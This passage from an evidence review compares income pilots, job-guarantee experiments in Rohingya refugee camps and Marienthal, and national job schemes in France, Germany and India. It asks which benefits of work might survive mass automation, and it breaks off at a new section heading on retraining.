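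Corinth and Mayhew used only the 30 pilots that assigned payments at random and published results for employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but the median effect was a fall of 0.5 points, and results ranged from −18.9 to +20.0 points. In the four pilots with more than 500 recipients, the share fell by an average of 3.2 points.

| Pilot | Recipients | Control group | Effect on share in work |
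|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | 4,992 | −4 points |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | 730 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 | 2,000 | −4 points |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | 1,402 | −5 points |
| The other 26 pilots | 100 to 402 each | Varies | +1.4 points on average |

Small samples explain why the results vary so widely. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. If a pilot has 150 recipients and 150 people in the control group, about half of each group works, and the payment has no effect on work, chance alone can easily produce a difference in employment of up to 11 percentage points in either direction. Corinth and Mayhew's average gives every pilot the same weight, so 110 recipients in Ithaca, New York, count for as much as 3,202 in Los Angeles. That average is still uncertain by about three percentage points either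 way. The four large pilots are a better guide because they include 55 per cent of all the recipients and chance affects their results less.

Many participants also dropped out of the surveys. In the 26 pilots where Corinth and Mayhew could work out the losses, an average of 37 per cent of people had dropped out by the end. Suppose 50 of 100 recipients have jobs and so do 50 of 100 people in the control group, but ten jobless recipients stop answering. Among the remaining recipients, 50 of 90 have jobs, or 56 per cent, so the payment seems to have raised employment by nearly six points. If working recipients dropped out instead, the error would go the other way. Large pilots can have this problem too, and the one in Los Angeles lost 55 per cent of its original sample. The OpenResearch trial is the best single piece of evidence because it kept nearly everyone and could check many of their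 answers against official records. Those records showed a bigger fall in employment than its surveys did, and nearly all the other pilots relied on surveys alone.

The Economic Security Project drew on more than 40 pilots, including some without random assignment, and on participants' own accounts. It found that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes with relevant results. Several of its examples compare the same people before and after. In Seattle, the share in work rose from 37 to 66 per cent, and in Saint Paul from 49 to 63 per cent. But people often join such programmes when they are short of work, and many would have found a job without the payments.

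The OpenResearch trial shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. According to its surveys, the share of recipients in work rose from 58 per cent at the start to an average of about 72 per cent during the trial. But in the control group, which received only $50 a month, the share rose from 59 to 74 per cent. The payments slightly reduced employment during a period when almost everyone's chances of finding work were improving.

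Results also depend on which outcome is measured. For Ithaca, the Economic Security Project reports that full-time work rose by 10 percentage points among recipients over the year, while Corinth and Mayhew list no effect on employment. Both can be right, because the first figure is a change within one group and counts only full-time jobs, while the second compares recipients with the control group and counts any paid work. Someone who moves from a part-time to a full-time job raises the first figure but doesn't change the second. With 110 recipients, the 10-point rise also amounts to only about 11 people.

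The reviews also give different impressions of what people do when they work less. The Economic Security Project says they often give up a second or third job to look after their children, and notes that single parents in the OpenResearch trial were 18 per cent less likely to hold two jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found that, across all recipients, the reduction in work came mostly from people leaving their main job, and time spent on childcare barely changed. Single parents may well be an exception, but they do not explain the overall result.

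The evidence suggests that payments as large as those in the OpenResearch trial modestly reduce employment. The Economic Security Project is more convincing when it argues that cash helps some people train or move to a better-paid job. In Arlington, Virginia, for example, median monthly earnings rose by 36 per cent among recipients and by 9 per cent in the control group. But that pilot had only 200 recipients, and the larger OpenResearch trial found no such improvement.

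### From a few people for three years to everyone for life

The trials are fairly good evidence that a modest unconditional income will not lead most people to leave their jobs within three years. The German payment was close to the poverty line for a person living alone, so recipients could have just about lived on it without working, but few, if any, chose to.

How far these results apply to a permanent payment depends on how much people saved for when the payments ended. In a standard economic model, someone who gets $1,000 a month for three years saves about 90 per cent of it and spends only about $95 a month more than the control group. If people behaved like this, a permanent payment might reduce work several times as much as the trial did. But the Americans spent nearly all the money as it arrived, or used it to make up for lower earnings, so their response may be fairly close to what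 a permanent $1,000 a month would cause, at least at first. The Germans saved over a third, so their response may be a weaker guide to the effects of a lifelong income.

The fall in employment could be larger if payments lasted longer. In the American trial it grew in the second and third years, then seemed to narrow towards the end, when recipients were looking harder for jobs. If the payments had had no end date, recipients would have had less reason to go back to work. But the Kenyan villagers who expected 12 years of payments put more into their businesses than those who expected two. A secure income can encourage people to start long projects as well as to stop working, and three years is too short to see which would matter more.

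Like the lottery studies, a trial that pays 107 people in a country of more than 80 million cannot show how a universal payment would change prices, wages, taxes or other people's behaviour. Corinth and Mayhew think a permanent, universal income would be more likely to change social norms around work. The evidence from Alaska and the Kenyan villages includes some of these wider effects, but only for small payments and in economies where extra spending creates jobs. After mass automation, machines might do most of the extra work, and the offset that Jones and Marinescu suggest for Alaska could largely disappear.

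The trials are least useful for judging what would happen to people's sense of purpose if they stopped working. The German gains came from a group in which nearly everyone kept a job, and Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work helped. Researchers could follow the few recipients who do leave work, but those people chose to leave and knew they could look for another job later. Someone replaced by a machine might have the same income but feel very differently about being out of work.

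## Does a guaranteed job give people something that cash does not?

The cash trials did not test this, because most of their recipients either had a job or could look for one. Two other experiments gave work to people who had none, one in refugee camps in Bangladesh and one in Marienthal, the Austrian village of the 1933 study. Among the refugees, paid work improved mental health far more than the same amount of cash. The Austrians benefited too, but their incomes rose when they started work, so it is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from the work itself. Almost everyone offered work in either place accepted, which suggests that they already wanted to work.

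### Work and cash in the Rohingya camps

In 2017 about 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 adults there who had not worked for at least two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whole blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a five-minute survey each week, for which the control group received 50 taka (about $0.60). The cash group received 450 taka a week, which the researchers estimate was enough to at least double a refugee's weekly consumption. The work group earned the same amount by working about three days a week.

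The job was simple and did not require reading. Four times each working day, workers walked around their block and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing by making tally marks under pictures of activities such as napping, praying or queuing for rations. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told workers that aid organisations would use the results to plan services. Each week, at least 98 per cent of workers completed their sheets.

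Work raised an index of seven measures of mental and social health by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, but the difference between work and cash is too large to be due to chance. The table shows the effect on each measure in the same units, with positive numbers indicating improvement.

| Measure | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
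| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Feeling of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Feeling of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |

Cash clearly improved only life satisfaction, and by nearly as much as work did, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have found little reason to prefer the job. Work reduced depression by more than a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the same camps, which reduced it by 0.15 standard deviations. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where people cannot easily raise their scores just to please a researcher. Six weeks after the job ended, former workers still scored higher than the cash group on a shorter version of the index.

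The advantage of work over cash seems to be concentrated among men. Men's index rose by 0.23 with work and 0.05 with cash. Women's rose by 0.17 with work and 0.09 with cash, a difference that could be due to chance. But the sample included fewer than half as many women as men, and only women whose husbands allowed them to take part. The benefit of work itself did not differ significantly between the sexes, so the experiment is weak evidence that women gain less from a job.

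### Why the work helped

Hussam and colleagues did not randomise most features of the job, so they had to infer the reasons from other evidence. Their best evidence is how people rated their own value to their families. Participants ranked themselves on a scale where the person who brought most value to the family was a ten. Workers' rankings rose by 0.11 standard deviations and the cash group's fell by 0.06. The difference between the groups is clear, although neither change is clear by itself. Cash slightly lowered men's rankings and slightly raised women's. Men in this conservative community are expected to provide for their families, and the researchers suggest that a payment that looks like a handout may remind them that they cannot.

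There was little sign that companionship or service to the community mattered. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and they had the extra conversations on their days off. Work barely changed how they ranked their own value to the community once the researchers accounted for how they ranked their value to their family. But the question may have missed some kinds of status, such as the prestige of working for an aid organisation.

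The results for time structure are harder to interpret. Some workers got a calendar of their working days for the full two months, while others learned their days a week ahead, and this made no difference to how stable they felt. But both groups had regular work, so the test cannot show whether a timetable is better than none. People who had been most idle beforehand did not gain more than others, which counts against the idea that the job simply relieved boredom.

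Doing the work, and not just having a job, seems to have mattered. Well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since a person had last worked. If people had only liked the idea of being employed, they should have felt much the same however recently they had worked.

### Choosing to work without pay

At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered workers a surprise ninth week of work. Each worker said which wages on a list they would accept. A random draw then set the wage, and only those who had agreed to that wage got the work. Workers had no reason to ask for more than they needed, because doing so could not raise their wage and could make them lose a week of work they wanted.

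About 70 per cent were willing to work an extra week without pay. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, more than a day's pay, to answer a short survey instead of working. More than half of all the workers still chose the unpaid week. Almost everyone who had said they wanted the extra week then did the work.

These workers would give up money to have the job, so their reservation wage was below zero. This is better evidence than the hypothetical answers in Jacobs's survey. But one more week of part-time work is a small commitment, and the refugees had little else to do. Some may also have hoped that it would lead to another job, although the researchers had told them there would be no more work. Hussam and colleagues tested whether such hopes explained the gains in well-being by giving a random half of participants a certificate they could show to employers, but it made no difference.

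### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Under a job guarantee, the government promises a paid job to everyone in a defined group who wants one. From October 2020 to March 2024, Lower Austria's public employment service ran a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. It covered residents who had been unemployed for nine months or more. Participants first had to attend about eight weeks of training and counselling to keep their unemployment benefits. The job itself was voluntary, and anyone who declined it kept full benefits.

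The jobs paid at least the minimum wage set by collective agreements, around €1,500 a month, compared with a local average of about €3,300. Some participants joined ordinary employers, and the state paid all their labour costs for three months and two thirds for the next nine. Most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, sewing, gardening and renovation. Staff tried to fit each job to the person, and offered part-time work to people with health problems or other obligations. One 60-year-old with several degrees, who had sent more than 600 applications in three years, took a job documenting the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

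Nobody who got a job offer after the training turned it down, but only 80 of the 112 people who qualified during the programme found a job. Thirteen of those jobs were ordinary ones without a subsidy.

Kasy and Lehner evaluated the programme in three ways. First, they paired the 62 initial participants by characteristics such as age, sex, education and health, and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared the 31 people who were due to have started work two months earlier with the 31 who had just begun training. Second, they compared the whole town with a synthetic control to check for harm to residents outside the programme. Third, they compared participants with similar long-term unemployed people in three other towns. This let them follow the effects for longer, but only about a third of the people they contacted in those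 towns answered the surveys.

### What the participants gained

The random comparison is the most reliable of the three, but only 43 people answered the questions about the benefits of work. The table shows their average scores, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The last column is the probability of a gap at least this large in the job's favour if the job had no effect.

| Benefit | In the programme's jobs | Still waiting | Gap | Probability by chance |
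|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (less financial strain) | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Status | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 17% |
| All six combined | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.1% |

Kasy and Lehner conclude that the programme had large positive effects on all five latent benefits. The evidence for the combined score is strong, but the gains in social contact, shared purpose and time structure could each be due to chance. The study included so few people that it could easily miss real effects of this size. Some people assigned to start early did not have a job yet, so the effect of working may be about twice as large as the table shows.

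Financial strain accounts for nearly a third of the gain in the combined score, so some of the improvement may have come from money. In February 2021 the early starters had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. No group received the extra money without a job. Kasy and Lehner doubt that €392 a month could explain effects this large, and their comparison with other towns gives that view some support. In that comparison, the income gap shrank from about €390 a month in early 2021 to about €140 a month in early 2022, but the gap in the combined score stayed roughly the same (0.12 and 0.13). If extra income had produced most of the benefit, the score gap should have narrowed too. This evidence is only indirect. The 2022 figures also include the people who started later, and few residents of the other towns replied.

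Participants were also more satisfied with their lives and less stressed by the pandemic, but there was no clear effect on anxiety, depression or physical health. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, also found no measurable short-run effect on health from a temporary job guarantee. Depression did improve in the refugee experiment, but the Austrian sample was too small to detect a similar improvement.

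Kasy and Lehner found no effect on preferences, by which they mean patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism and reciprocity. They had expected this, since a few weeks in a job should not change such traits. If participants had given positive answers just to please the interviewers, these scores might have risen too. The measures do not cover the wish to work, so the result is not evidence that work motivation stayed the same.

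### Employment and cost

Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Subsidised jobs account for 93 per cent of the difference. Participants also spent 29 more days in ordinary jobs and 9 more in self-employment. The guarantee therefore did not keep them out of other work, but it did not move many of them into such work.

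Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1 per cent of working-age residents, a larger fall than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, which could be due to chance, since roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well relative to their own synthetic controls. Short-term unemployment did not rise systematically, as it would have if each guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, but the programme was too small to rule out some replacement.

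Early forecasts suggested that the guarantee would pay for itself. *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (Institute for New Economic Thinking at the Oxford Martin School, 2023) put the cost at €29,841 per participant a year, slightly less than the roughly €30,000 it gave for unemployment benefits. The version of the study accepted for publication in 2026 is less favourable. In it, Kasy and Lehner estimate that the programme cost €237 per participant a month and raised participants' incomes by €102.

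The remaining €135 a month is roughly what the state paid for everything the programme provided besides income. If it had paid out the €237 in cash instead, each participant would have had about €135 more to spend, ignoring taxes. The guarantee was the better use of the money only if the non-monetary benefits to participants, plus results nobody paid for, such as a public vegetable garden, were worth at least that much. The researchers did not estimate this value, but €135 seems modest for a job that people chose freely and that improved their lives in several ways.

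### Did the jobs create a wish to work?

Neither experiment measured how much people wanted to work before and after they had a job. The available evidence suggests that both mostly provided work to people who already wanted it.

Before they could join, the refugees had to say that they were able and willing to work for two months. Residents regularly asked the researchers for work, often for *haather kaaj*, something to keep their hands busy. Everyone assigned to the work group accepted. Eight weeks in the job may have made them keener to do it, but the researchers offered the unpaid week only to people who had already done the work. If they had also offered it to the cash group, comparing the two groups would have shown whether doing the job made people want it more.

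In Marienthal, some people seem to have lost hope of finding a job but still wanted one. Kasy and Lehner summarise interviews by the sociologists Quinz and Flecker, who divided participants into three types. Some had health problems or broken careers, had given up on finding stable work elsewhere and were grateful for the chance. Others wanted to improve their skills and move to an ordinary employer. The third type had given up after a serious setback and saw the job as a source of fulfilment before retirement. People still in training already rated their own social status higher than unemployed people in other towns rated theirs. The prospect of a job may have raised these ratings, though the training may have helped too.

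Money was part of the attraction. *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) surveyed unemployed people across Austria and randomly set the monthly pay of a hypothetical guaranteed job at €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000. The lowest was about equal to average unemployment benefits. Willingness to take the job rose most sharply between €1,000 and €1,500. The jobs in Marienthal paid around €1,500, so the fact that nobody refused them does not show that people would have worked for no more than their benefits.

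Most people in Lehner's survey supported both a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income, but support for the job was consistently higher. The terms somewhat favoured the job, because the guaranteed income would have replaced existing benefits while the job would have been an extra option. Even so, hardly anyone supported the income but opposed the job, which is evidence against the idea that unemployed people mainly want more money and to be left alone.

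A guarantee could also weaken motivation. In a standard model of job search, people look harder when they have more to gain from a new job. Someone eight months unemployed who knows that a guaranteed job is available after nine has less to gain from finding another one now, so they should search less. The opposite seemed to happen in Gramatneusiedl. At every stage before nine months of unemployment, residents found work at a higher rate than unemployed people in the comparison towns. The promise of a job may have kept them from becoming discouraged, but Kasy and Lehner did not plan this test in advance or report how uncertain the result is. The result is better evidence that the guarantee did not greatly harm motivation than that it helped.

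Wanting to work is also different from organising work for oneself. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have arranged a similar activity themselves but had not. This fits Jahoda's doubt that people can replace a job with activities of their own. If she was right, a government may not need to persuade people to want work, but someone would still have to provide it.

### Who would gain from a guaranteed job after mass automation

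The participants in both experiments were likely to benefit from a job. The refugees had almost no legal way to earn a living, and the Austrians had been unemployed for an average of more than four of the previous ten years. Kasy and Lehner suggest in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that guaranteed jobs help the long-term unemployed most, while a basic income may do more for people without such disadvantages. The German cash trial fits this, since nearly all the people who benefited from the money already had jobs. Someone who likes their free time and would gladly leave work for a guaranteed income might gain little from a guaranteed job.

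The work was also better than many real jobs. The refugees worked about seven and a half hours a week for a kind employer, and the Austrians had support from social workers and tasks chosen to suit them. A government that had to find jobs for millions of people might not be able to offer the same conditions.

Novelty is more likely to explain the refugees' gains than the Austrians'. A new activity in a place with little to do may be exciting for eight weeks but dull after a year. In Marienthal, the gains were still there in February 2022, 14 months after the early starters were due to begin work. That was the second and last survey Kasy and Lehner report, so the results do not show whether the gains lasted until the programme ended in 2024.

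The hardest thing to judge is how much the gains depended on what other people expected. In Gramatneusiedl about 5 per cent of people were unemployed, so a job made participants more like their neighbours, and status was the latent benefit that rose most. In the camps a job was rare and respected. Only about one participant in ten had worked in the previous month, but about three quarters had worked in Myanmar, and families still expected men to provide for them. After mass automation, people might no longer admire someone for earning a wage, particularly if the government offered a job to anyone who asked.

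If the benefits come from being useful, they might last longer, but the work would have to be useful. The refugees believed that aid organisations needed their counts, and people in Gramatneusiedl could pick vegetables from the garden that participants had planted. Neither experiment tested work that participants knew a machine could do better.

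## Do public job programmes keep their benefits at national scale?

Subsidised jobs in France and Germany have improved the lives of thousands of people who had been out of work for years, but most of the people they were meant for never got one. India's programme gave tens of millions of households short spells of manual labour. It raised rural wages, but officials turned away many people who wanted work and paid many others late.

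| | France | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Zero long-term unemployment territories, from 2016 | Participation Opportunities Act, from 2019 | Rural employment guarantee, from 2006 |
| Who could join | Volunteers out of work for at least a year | People out of work for at least two years, or on benefits for most of the past seven | Any rural household |
| The job | Permanent, at the minimum wage, for as many hours as the worker chooses | An ordinary contract, with a wage subsidy for two or five years | Up to 100 days of manual work a year |
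| People in it | About 4,300 in late 2026 | Roughly 50,000 in 2021 | About 60 million households in 2023–24 |
| Public cost | €26,600 a year per full-time job, about half of which comes back | In the two-year version, 75% of wage costs in year one and 50% in year two | About 340 rupees ($4) per day of work |

### France's permanent jobs

An anti-poverty charity, ATD Quart Monde, developed the French scheme from the beliefs that nobody is unemployable if the job suits them, that there is plenty of useful work to do, and that long-term unemployment costs the public more than jobs would. In each area, a local committee looks for long-term unemployed people, and a company set up for the purpose hires those who volunteer, regardless of skill. The company is not allowed to compete with local businesses, so it does work that nobody else in the area is doing, such as running a repair workshop, a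 low-cost grocery or a market garden.

*Evaluation d'impact et analyse coût-bénéfices de la seconde vague de l'Expérimentation* (Batut, Daviot and colleagues, 2025) used official records to compare people the companies had hired with similar jobless people in similar areas. It estimates that 77 per cent of those hired would otherwise have had no job at first, and 62 per cent would still have had none two years later. Their average monthly income rose from €700 to about €1,500. Bucher, Cloarec and colleagues (2025), in the official scientific committee's report, *Vers une garantie d'emploi ?*, call the average effect of 74 percentage points the largest they know of for a programme of this kind. But everyone in the group had just been given a job, so the figure mainly shows how few would have found one on their own.

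The scheme fell far short of zero long-term unemployment. Each area hired about 50 people, though hundreds were eligible. Two thirds of those who volunteered between 2021 and mid-2024 had not joined one of the companies by the end of that period. Those who got a job had waited six months on average, and many had done unpaid work for the project while they waited. Bucher and colleagues add that a vacancy is often not enough, because people also have problems with health, childcare, transport or housing.

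Permanent contracts make the shortage of places worse, because only about one worker in ten leaves each year. Those who leave are more likely to retire or stop looking for work than to take another job. Batut and colleagues compared the scheme with France's older subsidised workshops, which offer temporary contracts. Two years after starting, people in the new scheme were 40 percentage points more likely to be in work, but the workshops moved slightly more people into ordinary jobs.

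The evidence on well-being is more limited. Jany-Catrice and Vatan (2026) reviewed ten years of research, including many qualitative studies, in *Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée*, a policy brief from the national research centre CNRS. They conclude that lasting work improved people's self-esteem, health and social ties, though some workers were disappointed or unhappy in their jobs.

Part of the unhappiness came from having too little to do. Local committees decided how many people a company hired, and staff numbers often grew faster than the work available. Some companies filled the time with tasks meant only to keep people busy. The fund that runs the scheme also pressed companies to earn at least €5,000 to €8,000 a year per full-time worker, but 63 per cent earned less than €5,000. To raise more money, some closed activities that workers had chosen and moved the workers to other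 tasks, in some places replacing market gardening with subcontracting for large firms.

### What the French jobs cost

ATD Quart Monde had estimated that each long-term unemployed person cost the public €16,000 to €18,000 a year, enough to pay for a job at the minimum wage. The actual savings were smaller, partly because many of the people hired had been receiving fewer benefits than the charity assumed. Bucher and colleagues put the subsidy at €26,600 a year per full-time job and the savings from lower benefits and extra tax at €12,900 to €15,300. The net cost is therefore €11,300 to €13,700 a year per job, plus a start-up grant of €6,200.

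Batut and colleagues found no significant effect, positive or negative, on other residents' jobs or incomes, although supporters had hoped that the scheme would also revive the local economy. The companies sold too little to help other businesses much or take customers from them. In *L’expérimentation « Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée »* (2025), France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, judged the work useful but not very productive. It concluded that only a limited number of areas could copy the scheme, because it depends on close attention to each person and on committed local partners.

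The French parliament has nevertheless made the experiment permanent. The National Assembly passed a bill in January 2026, and the Senate amended it in June. Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026) reports that the Assembly accepted the Senate's version in November by 258 votes to 3, with the experiment due to expire on 31 December. Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026) dates the law to 30 November and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

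The law keeps the scheme voluntary, with permanent contracts and hours that workers choose, but it does not create a right to a job. Under the Senate's text, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à exercer l’accès à l’emploi* (2026), a local commission must first check whether an applicant could work elsewhere, and each year's budget limits what the state pays. The government has proposed €63 million for 2027, which the scheme's national association calls a 20 per cent cut that could eliminate 1,200 jobs. The labour minister has promised to pay the state's share of every existing job in 2027. However, the law lets departments, the local authorities that help fund the jobs, withdraw with a year's notice, and the minister has refused to replace any funding lost that way.

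### Germany's subsidised contracts

Germany tested the idea before passing its law. A pilot from 2015 to 2018 paid the wages of up to 20,000 people who had been on welfare for at least four years and had health problems, children at home or both. They worked 28 hours a week on average, mostly for public bodies and charities, and about 60 per cent did social work, gardening, crafts or caretaking. *Do Job Creation Schemes Improve the Social Integration and Well-Being* (Ivanov, Pfeiffer and Pohlan, 2019) compared participants with similar people outside the pilot. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

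| Measure | After 7 months | After 18 months | After 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Feeling part of society | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Social status | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The effects shrank, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to people in the comparison group finding jobs and catching up. The share of that group in work rose from 26 to 36 per cent. If the benefit came entirely from having a job, this rise would have reduced the effect on life satisfaction from 0.57 to about 0.49, but it fell to 0.38. Participants leaving early may explain some of the further drop, and so may chance, since only 443 pairs of people remained in the last survey. People tiring of the work does not explain the decline, because scores among those who stayed in the pilot held steady and their life satisfaction rose. In the American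 cash trial, by contrast, the gains faded after a year.

Most of the wage replaced welfare payments, so participants were only about €280 a month better off. The German cash trial paid more than four times as much but raised life satisfaction by less than the pilot initially did. However, nearly all the cash recipients already had jobs, while the people in the pilot had been on welfare for seven years on average and had more room to improve. Even so, €280 a month is unlikely to explain the pilot's whole gain. This fits the finding from the Rohingya camps that work can do more than cash for people who have neither.

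The wages cost the government roughly the same €3,350 on top of the welfare it would have paid anyway. This is far below the French figure, but it leaves out coaching and administration. The French workers had also been receiving less in benefits, so their wages replaced less public spending. Ivanov and colleagues put a monetary value on the rise in life satisfaction and concluded that it was worth at least as much as the net cost.

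The 2019 Act made such jobs a regular part of German policy. Its shorter programme pays part of an employer's wage costs for two years. Its longer one covers the full minimum wage at first, then tapers off over five years. *"Eingliederung von Langzeitarbeitslosen" im SGB II* (Schiele, 2025) compares participants in the shorter programme with similar people who did not take part. The jobs improved participants' feeling of belonging and their satisfaction with life, health and living standards. About 63 per cent of the initial gain remained after the subsidy ended.

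The gains lasted better for people who stayed in work, and Schiele concludes that lasting employment secures the gains. The link could partly run the other way, since people who feel better find it easier to keep a job. But if Schiele is right, a temporary job has lasting benefits mainly when it leads to another one.

*Evaluation des Teilhabechancengesetzes*, a 2024 report by the German employment agency's research institute (IAB), found that both programmes improved social integration and found no sign that subsidised workers had replaced regular ones. It was too early to tell what happens when the five-year subsidy runs out, because most participants were still in the programme. Women were under-represented in the German programmes, but they are the majority in the French scheme, which offers more service work and lets people choose their hours.

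### Why the One-Euro-Jobs did less

Germany's earlier One-Euro-Jobs had weaker results. People kept their benefits and earned an extra euro or two an hour for work that was usually part-time and lasted only a few months. They had no ordinary employment contract, and job centres could cut the benefits of those who refused the work. Of the studies Ivanov and colleagues review, one links these jobs to higher life satisfaction, another finds only weak evidence of this, and a third finds no general improvement in people's sense of belonging. A study of German welfare-to-work programmes in general found slightly worse mental health.

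About three quarters of the people in the 2015 pilot had previously done a One-Euro-Job. Because the two programmes reached many of the same people, the difference is more likely to come from the jobs. But the pilot offered better contracts, longer jobs, closer matching and voluntary entry all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. Its participants had also been out of work for longer when they joined, and people who have been out of work longer tend to gain more from a job.

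### India's 100 days of work

India's 2005 law promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, such as digging ponds or building roads. Officials had to provide the work within 15 days of a request or pay an allowance. The scheme did not need to check who was poor, because few people with better options would volunteer for hard labour at low pay. In 2023–24 the average household that took part worked about 52 days, and women did more than half the work.

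The government started the scheme in the poorest districts and extended it to the rest by 2008. In *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, Imbert and Papp (2015) used this delay to compare districts that had the scheme with those still waiting. In the dry season, when farms need fewer workers, wages for casual labour rose by nearly 5 per cent more where the scheme had begun. People also did less private work, since some switched to public jobs. Poor households, including those that never joined the scheme, gained a good deal from the higher private wages.

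A later experiment found an even larger effect on wages. Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric payment cards that paid workers faster and made it harder for officials to steal their wages. It rolled the cards out in random order across areas with about 19 million people. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) found in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* that the reform raised the earnings of households registered for the scheme by 14 per cent. Only about a seventh of that increase came from the scheme itself, and the rest came from private employers, who paid higher wages and hired more people.

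Higher wages usually lead employers to hire fewer workers. But where a few landowners control most of the jobs, they can keep pay low by hiring fewer people than would be willing to work. A public job gives workers an alternative, so landowners can no longer keep wages down by limiting hiring. Consistent with this, private employment grew most in villages where a few people owned much of the land. The lowest wage workers would accept also rose. This effect depends on landowners needing labour, so it would largely disappear if machines did the farm work more cheaply.

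Both studies measured wages, work and income, so they provide little evidence about whether the work gave people a sense of purpose. The scheme also often failed to provide work or pay wages on time. Dutta, Murgai and colleagues (2012), in *Does India's Employment Guarantee Scheme Guarantee Employment?*, found that 45 per cent of rural households wanted work from the scheme in 2009–10, and that 44 per cent of those got none. Narayanan, Dhorajiwala and Golani (2019), in *Analysis of Payment Delays and Delay Compensation in MGNREGA*, examined millions of payments in ten states and found that only 21 per cent arrived within the legal limit of 15 days.

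In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the scheme with a new law, the Viksit Bharat – Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act. It raises the guarantee to 125 days of work a year but limits how much the central government gives each state. Most states must also pay 40 per cent of the cost, whereas the central government used to pay all the wages for unskilled work. States can suspend the work for up to 60 days a year during sowing and harvest, which helps farmers find labour but removes workers' alternative to farm work when farms need them most. The extra days will help little if a state runs out of money to pay for them, and rationing was already common under the old law.

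### What makes a public job feel worthwhile

None of these studies randomly varied one feature of the job while keeping the others the same, so the evidence on which features matter is indirect. It is strongest for long contracts. In Germany, people still in the pilot after two and a half years were as satisfied as at the start, and the gains from the later programme lasted best among those who stayed in work. But in France, where contracts are long, few people leave, so few places open up for other volunteers.

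How well the job suits the worker seems to matter too, especially for people with health problems or family duties. The French companies let workers choose their hours, which made a job possible for many single mothers and disabled people. In the German pilot, caseworkers tried to match each person with a suitable employer, and people with health problems gained more than others. Those who left early most often blamed their health or said the work was too much for them. The next most common reasons were tasks they had not expected and conflicts with colleagues or managers.

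People also need to believe that the work is useful. In the German pilot, 92 per cent of participants found their work meaningful, and they rated their job satisfaction at 8.3 out of 10. In the French companies, a worker with nothing to do gets the wage and the colleagues but can see that nobody needs them. Work can be useful without being highly productive. The French audit office found that many of the jobs met real local needs even though they brought in little money.

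The case for voluntary entry is plausible but harder to test, because people who volunteer probably expect to enjoy the job and might benefit more than others even if compulsion did no harm. Evaluations of voluntary programmes are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government assigned the same jobs to everyone without work.

How much pay matters depends on what people have to live on. For poor households in India, pay was the main point of the work. In the German pilot, a fairly small rise in income came with a large rise in life satisfaction, so the amount may matter less once people's basic needs are met. A regular wage may still help by showing that an employer values the work. Participants' social status rose only a little. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this may be because the jobs were temporary and paid the minimum wage.

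### Which of these would remain after mass automation

A government with enough money could still offer voluntary jobs with decent pay, suitable hours and permanent contracts. It might even find this easier than France does now. The French companies moved people off work they had chosen because the companies needed revenue, and a government with ample income from automated production could remove that requirement. But sales also show that somebody wants what the workers make, so a company without sales would need another way to find out whether its work was useful.

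The jobs would probably save the government less money on benefits. In France and Germany, governments recover part of the cost because workers no longer claim benefits. If everyone received a basic income whether or not they worked, there would be no such saving.

Keeping the work useful would be the hardest condition to meet. The French companies are allowed to do only work that local businesses leave undone, mostly because it isn't profitable, and many already struggle to find enough of it. If machines made repairs, gardening and deliveries very cheap, businesses could profitably do much of this work without people, leaving less for the French companies.

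The remaining jobs would be those that people prefer a person to do, such as keeping an isolated neighbour company. Such work is already a large part of public job programmes. In the German pilot, 31 per cent of participants did social work, and the French companies run services to reduce loneliness and support older people. But these programmes employ thousands of people, not millions, and it is unclear how many lonely people would want visits from someone the government was paying mainly to keep busy.

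## Does retraining keep displaced people attached to work?

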